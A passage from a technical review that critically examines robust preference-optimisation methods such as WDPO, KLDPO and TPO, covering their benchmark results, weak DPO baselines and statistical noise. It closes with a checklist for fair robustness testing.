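| The penalty stays at zero | Yes-or-no labels in DPO-PRO |

Large differences between repeated runs are another warning sign. Mandal and colleagues trained robust reward models five times at each radius and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response comparisons. Average accuracy was 72.9% (standard error 0.5 points) at a total variation radius of 0.2, 61.0% (4.0 points) at 0.4, and 46.4% (8.7 points) at 1.0, where each update uses only the worst-fitted pair in the batch. Their robust DPO policies also became less consistent. On test pairs from the training dataset, the reported error rose from 0.02 points at a radius of 0.2 to 0.3 at 0.4, even though average accuracy improved slightly. A single run at a large radius can therefore look good by chance, and training two or three times with different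 random seeds is a simple way to check.

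## Testing whether the penalty improved robustness

To test robustness, researchers need to compare a penalised policy with plain DPO twice, once on data like the training pairs and once after a shift. If the penalised policy outperforms DPO by the same amount both times, it is simply a better policy, perhaps because DPO overfitted or had a poor learning rate. A robust penalty should help more after the shift, and it may lower accuracy somewhat when there is no shift. Many published gains do not follow this pattern.

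### Shifts from one reward to another

In the emotion test of Xu and colleagues, a GPT-2 model continues social-media posts, and a second GPT-2 model scores the continuations for emotions such as anger and fear. The training labels come from a reward that gives anger a weight of 0.1 and fear a weight of 0.9. The researchers scored the trained policies under other weights as well. DPO did best close to the training weights and much worse as the weight moved towards anger. WDPO and KLDPO performed consistently across the range and beat DPO after the shift.

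A steady score is not enough, though. When the reward is a weighted average, a policy's score at anger weight $\alpha$ is $\alpha A + (1-\alpha)F$, where $A$ and $F$ are its average anger and fear scores. The score is a straight line in $\alpha$, and it is flat whenever $A$ and $F$ are equal. Here are three invented policies:

| Policy | Fear $F$ | Anger $A$ | Score at $\alpha = 0.1$ | Score at $\alpha = 0.9$ |
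|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised in fear | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Less specialised | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| No preference training | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Even without training, the starting model is the steadiest of the three policies and outperforms the specialised one after the shift. A plot of this kind should therefore include it.

In their second test, Xu and colleagues used ArmoRM, a reward model that rates responses on 19 separate objectives, such as honesty and verbosity. They had LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct write two responses to each prompt in the public HelpSteer2 dataset, then used an equal mixture of two objectives to choose the preferred one. They trained policies on three such mixtures and scored each policy on five measures, at least three of which were not in its training mixture. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five measures in every case.

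One training mixture combined correctness and helpfulness, which are also two of the five test measures, and the robust methods beat DPO even on those two. Resistance to a shift cannot explain that part of the gain, but overfitting by DPO could. All the models in this test trained for four epochs, whereas DPO did best after two in the leaderboard experiment, which used the same base model and source of prompts. Ratings of helpfulness, correctness and coherence also tend to rise together, so moving from one to another is probably a milder shift than moving from fear to anger.

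Sahu and Wells repeated both tests with DRO-REBEL, their robust version of REBEL, and added a third in which the policy faces a new domain, Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. They report that DRO-REBEL beat earlier robust and non-robust methods. Comparing it with DPO or WDPO mixes the effect of the robust term with the effect of switching from DPO to REBEL. REBEL fits the size of each reward gap, while DPO learns only which response won, so reward gaps of 0.1 and 3 give DPO the same label. Comparing DRO-REBEL with plain REBEL on the same rewards isolates the effect of the robust term.

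### Four simulated shifts

Jian and Yang built a larger emotion benchmark for TPO. Each model wrote eight continuations of a post, and the two with the highest and lowest reward formed a preference pair. The reward put a weight of 0.2 on anger and 0.8 on fear. At test time they changed the mix of text clusters, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, swapped the two reward weights, or did all three. They measured preference accuracy on the test pairs.

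The next table separates TPO's gain over DPO without a shift from its average gain over the four shifted tests.

| Model | DPO, no shift | TPO's gain, no shift | DPO, shifted | TPO's gain, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 86.87% | +0.08 | 82.63% | +2.57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.60% | +1.09 | 76.08% | +3.95 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 88.75% | +1.82 | 87.60% | +1.11 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 85.24% | +5.31 | 83.98% | +5.24 |

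TPO helps the two Qwen models mainly after a shift, as a robust method should, but it helps the two LLaMA models at least as much without a shift. The gain of more than 5 points on LLaMA-3.2-3B is the largest in the table, but it isn't evidence of robustness because it is a general improvement in accuracy. Jian and Yang observe that within each model family the gain is larger where DPO's accuracy is lower, and they attribute this to headroom, although a poorly tuned DPO baseline would produce the same pattern.

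The simulated shifts are also mild. Reversing a random share $t$ of labels lowers an accuracy of $a$ to $a - t(2a-1)$. Swapping the reward weights lowered DPO's accuracy by 1.8 to 4.6 points, as much as randomly reversing about 2% to 8% of the labels would. For all four models, DPO did better under the three shifts combined than under one of those shifts alone. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, it scored 82.60% with all three and 81.80% with only the new mix of clusters. Differences between the test sets may therefore be about as large as the effects of the shifts.

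On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the results did not show the expected pattern, in which each of TPO's three parts helps most against its own kind of shift. When the mix of clusters changed, group weights alone reached 82.96%, the prompt search alone 82.84% and the label hinge alone 82.77%, against 81.80% for DPO. When preferences shifted, the prompt search beat the hinge. These results give little support for diagnosing the shift first and choosing a penalty to match, although the clusters are a poor stand-in for groups of people.

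**An outside check on WDPO.** Jian and Yang also ran WDPO, which they did not invent, and it did well on one model and badly on the other. On Qwen2.5-0.5B its average rank among seven methods was 3.20, against 5.30 for DPO. On LLaMA-3.2-1B it was 5.80, against 4.15 for DPO. (A lower rank is better, and the ranks cover average and worst-group accuracy with and without a shift.) The differences in average accuracy are easier to interpret:

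| Test | WDPO minus DPO, Qwen2.5-0.5B | WDPO minus DPO, LLaMA-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | −2.00 | −1.22 |
| Mix of clusters | +0.92 | −0.99 |
| Synonyms in prompts | +1.91 | −0.03 |
| Reward weights | +1.08 | −1.63 |
| All three | +1.61 | −0.73 |

In the Qwen column, WDPO loses without the shift and gains with it, as one would hope from a robust method. In the LLaMA column, it only loses. Each figure compares averages over three runs. The differences on Qwen range from about two to eight standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Those on LLaMA are at most about three standard errors, and most are smaller, so the losses there are less certain. The contrast may be due to the scale of the models' embeddings, which changes the effect of a given WDPO radius.

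Jian and Yang tested TPO, with its group and prompt parts switched off, on training data in which an attacker had flipped labels at random. It generally beat DPO on LLaMA-3.2-1B. This shows some tolerance of labelling errors, but it doesn't test robustness to a change in whose preferences count, because those people stayed the same. The researchers also tuned every method on clean validation labels, which a developer with poisoned data would not have.

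### Training on one dataset and testing on others

Mandal and colleagues tested their total variation method on existing datasets instead of simulating a shift. They trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large preference dataset. They then measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source and on two other sets: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which covers answers to multi-turn questions. These are some of the results for robust DPO, with radius 0 standing for plain DPO:

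| Radius $\rho$ | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 0.2 | 61.7% | 69.0% | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 62.2% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| 0.8 | 64.4% | 70.6% | 63.5% |
| 1.0 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

At a radius of 0.4, accuracy rises by 3.3 points on MT-Bench (standard error 0.9) and by only 1.3 on Unified-Feedback. This is the experiment's best evidence of robustness, but accuracy on HHH-Alignment falls slightly at the same radius. At 0.8, the robust policy gains more on the original data than on either new dataset.

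Accuracy on Unified-Feedback keeps rising up to a radius of 1, which is odd because a robust objective normally gives up some fit to the training distribution. Plain DPO may not have finished learning, in which case concentrating on the hardest pairs would speed up learning. Training plain DPO for longer would test this explanation.

For reward models, the gains are within chance variation. On RewardBench, the best radius, 0.2, raised average accuracy by only 0.6 points, about one standard error. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.4% on reasoning, about two standard errors, but fell from 45.0% to 42.5% on the difficult chat comparisons. That fall is about 3.5 standard errors, the clearest difference of the three.

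Mandal and colleagues also highlight gains on four of the seven reasoning subsets, the largest being 23.4 points. Each gain is for whichever of six radii scored best on that subset, with only one run per radius. Even if six scores differ only by chance, the best is expected to be about 1.3 standard deviations above their mean. The 23.4-point gain evidently came from a lucky run, because it used a radius of 0.4, at which reasoning accuracy averaged only 52.1% over five runs, well below the standard model.

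Their robust version of PPO, trained on 5,000 items, gave smaller differences. On HHH-Alignment, the standard policy scored 66.9%, and the robust one scored 68.1% at a radius of 0.1 and between 66.2% and 67.9% at the other radii. On MT-Bench, only the radius of 0.1 gave a visible gain, 1.7 points with a standard error of about 1.

### Leaderboard scores and the DPO baseline

The largest reported gains are on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a set of six benchmarks hosted by Hugging Face. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, MATH uses hard competition problems, and MuSR consists of reasoning puzzles told as stories. BBH covers mixed reasoning tasks, GPQA covers graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro covers general knowledge. These scores mainly show how much of a model's general ability survives preference training. They don't depend on anyone's preferences, so they don't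 test robustness to preference shift.

Xu and colleagues started from LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it with plain DPO as a baseline, as did Jian and Yang. All scores in the table are percentages. The KLDPO column shows results for a temperature of 0.01, and the TPO column for a label radius of 0.005.

| Benchmark | DPO, Xu and colleagues | KLDPO | DPO, Jian and Yang | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
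| IFEval | 62 | 75 | 75.4 | 79.6 |
| BBH | 50 | 51 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| MATH | 3 | 22 | 19.5 | 20.7 |
| GPQA | 29 | 31 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| MuSR | 44 | 36 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 33 | 37 | 36.8 | 37.1 |

KLDPO appears to add 13 points on IFEval and 19 on MATH, but its scores are within 3 points of the other team's plain DPO on every benchmark. Much of the reported gain at this size may therefore come from a weak baseline.

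Other figures from Xu and colleagues also suggest that something went wrong with their 8-billion-parameter DPO run. The model scored 3% on MATH, while their 1-billion-parameter DPO model scored 8%. A short preference run would not make a model that large forget nearly all its mathematics, so it more likely changed how the model writes out its answers. The model's IFEval score also fell from 62% after two epochs to 53% after four, and stopping before two epochs might have given a higher score.

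The training pipelines differ in several ways:

| Setting | Xu and colleagues | Jian and Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
| Pairs | Best and worst of ten responses, by ArmoRM score | Best and worst response, by ArmoRM score |
| β | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.000005 |
| Pairs per update | 128 | 64 |
| Epochs | 2 | 1 |

With β at 0.01, the policy can move ten times as far from the reference policy for the same margin, but the learning rate is also ten times lower. These settings alone are not enough to establish which team's DPO policy moved further, and the results tables do not include a KL divergence. Differences in evaluation may also contribute, since IFEval scores can depend on prompt formatting.

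The length of training further complicates the comparison. Xu and colleagues compare models after two epochs, but they describe the LLaMA runs as eight epochs long, with a learning rate that rises for the first 10% of training and then falls along a cosine curve. If the two-epoch models are checkpoints from those runs, the learning rate was still at 93% of its peak when they were saved. A DPO run planned for two epochs would have brought the rate down to zero and might have done better.

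The weak baseline explains less of KLDPO's lead for the smaller models. At 3 billion parameters, KLDPO scored 74% on IFEval, compared with 55% for the DPO baseline in the same paper and 61.5% for Jian and Yang's. At 1 billion, the scores were 56%, 48% and 51.3% respectively. KLDPO may have a real advantage here, or it may have changed the models less, since low temperatures pull the policy strongly towards the reference policy. The starting models' scores would help to distinguish these explanations, but neither paper includes them in its leaderboard tables.

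KLDPO's gains at 8 billion parameters are also narrower than the averages suggest. At a temperature of 0.005, KLDPO beat the two-epoch DPO model on 20 of the 39 subtasks that Xu and colleagues list, lost on 13 and tied on 6. It won all seven maths subtasks, so on the rest it won 13 and lost 13. The largest losses were on MuSR, where KLDPO scored 34% and 36% at its two temperatures and DPO scored 44%. Nearly all of this loss came from lower scores on puzzles about where objects are (from 40% to 26%) and how to assign people to teams (from 35% to 24% and 28%). Scores on murder mysteries hardly changed.

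TPO's gains over its own, stronger baseline are small. The largest at 8 billion parameters is 4.2 points on IFEval. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Raising the label radius from 0.005 to 0.01 lowered the IFEval score by 2.1 points, although it changed the gradient weight at a margin of 2 by only 0.005. Differences of about 2 points therefore probably reflect chance variation between runs.

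Jian and Yang trained LLaMA-3.2-1B with each of four methods, using the same data and schedule. The average leaderboard scores were 28.95 for Dr. DPO, 28.77 for TPO, 28.30 for DPO and 28.00 for WDPO. WDPO scored 3.4 points below DPO on IFEval, whereas Xu and colleagues had found it 1 to 4 points above. Dr. DPO had the highest leaderboard average but came last of the seven methods on both models in the emotion tests, so a good leaderboard score is weak evidence of robustness to a change in preferences.

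### Limits of the measurements

Preference accuracy cannot detect the main benefit of a margin penalty. Suppose one policy has a margin of 4 on every pair and another has a margin of 1, and both rank every pair as the training labels do. If users then reverse 20% of the labels, both policies have an accuracy of 80%. But the average loss is 0.82 for the first and 0.51 for the second, because the first is far more confident where it is wrong.

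Using one reward model for both training labels and test scores can hide errors. If ArmoRM overrates long answers, a policy trained on its labels learns to write long answers, and ArmoRM then gives them high scores. Testing on a different ArmoRM objective does not remove the problem, because the objectives come from the same network and may share mistakes. The emotion tests have the same weakness. Scores from a separate judge would help, and ratings from people in the population the developer is worried about would be better still.

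Xu and colleagues, Mandal and colleagues, and Jian and Yang all used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most of their tests under distribution shift used models with 3 billion or fewer. Their results may not hold for larger models, and it is hard to predict whether the penalty would help those models more or less. A larger model may overfit a small preference dataset more easily, but it may also start with a better representation of how users' tastes vary.

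Few of the results include a measure of chance variation. Jian and Yang give standard deviations over three runs for the emotion tests on their two smallest models, but none for the leaderboard. Xu and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor intervals in their leaderboard tables. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.7 points, the difference between two methods with three runs each has a standard error of 0.57 points, so a gain of 1 point is not clearly distinguishable from chance. Eight runs per method reduce the standard error to 0.35 points.

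### A checklist for a fair test

1. **Tune DPO as thoroughly as the robust method.** TPO's search grid has 640 combinations. Jian and Yang say that they tuned the baselines over comparable ranges where the original papers gave any, but they list none for DPO. A fair baseline varies β, the learning rate and the number of epochs, and picks the stopping point on validation data. It is also worth including label smoothing as a second baseline.
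2. **Include the starting model.** If it beats every trained policy after the shift, the robust method has only limited the damage.
3. **Match the distance from the reference policy.** Train DPO at four or five values of β, measure the KL divergence of each policy on the same prompts, and plot the shifted score against it. Suppose DPO scores 80% at a divergence of 5 and 76% at 20. A robust policy that scores 79% at a divergence of 8 may look better than the second DPO policy, but a straight line between the two DPO points gives 79.2% at that distance. Raising β would have worked just as well.
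4. **Report the unshifted score beside the shifted one**, and subtract the first gain from the second. Give the average loss as well as accuracy, so that overconfidence is visible.
5. **Report the worst group, with enough pairs in each group.** A group that makes up 3% of 2,000 test pairs has only 60, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 5 points. If six groups of that size all have a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest measured accuracy will still average about 74%. Equal numbers of test pairs per group reduce this problem, and the groups should be groups of people wherever the data allow it.
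6. **Keep the final shift out of tuning.** A developer could choose the radius on labels from one country and test on labels from another. Choosing the best of several radii on the test set itself overstates the gain.
7. **Repeat the training with different random seeds**, and give intervals for the difference between methods.
8. **Have new people label the same pairs.** This changes the preferences while holding the prompts and responses fixed, which switching to another dataset does not. For the final comparison, people from the new population can choose between responses from the robust policy and the tuned DPO policy. With 1,000 independent choices, the win rate has a standard error of 1.6 points, enough to detect a preference of 55 to 45.
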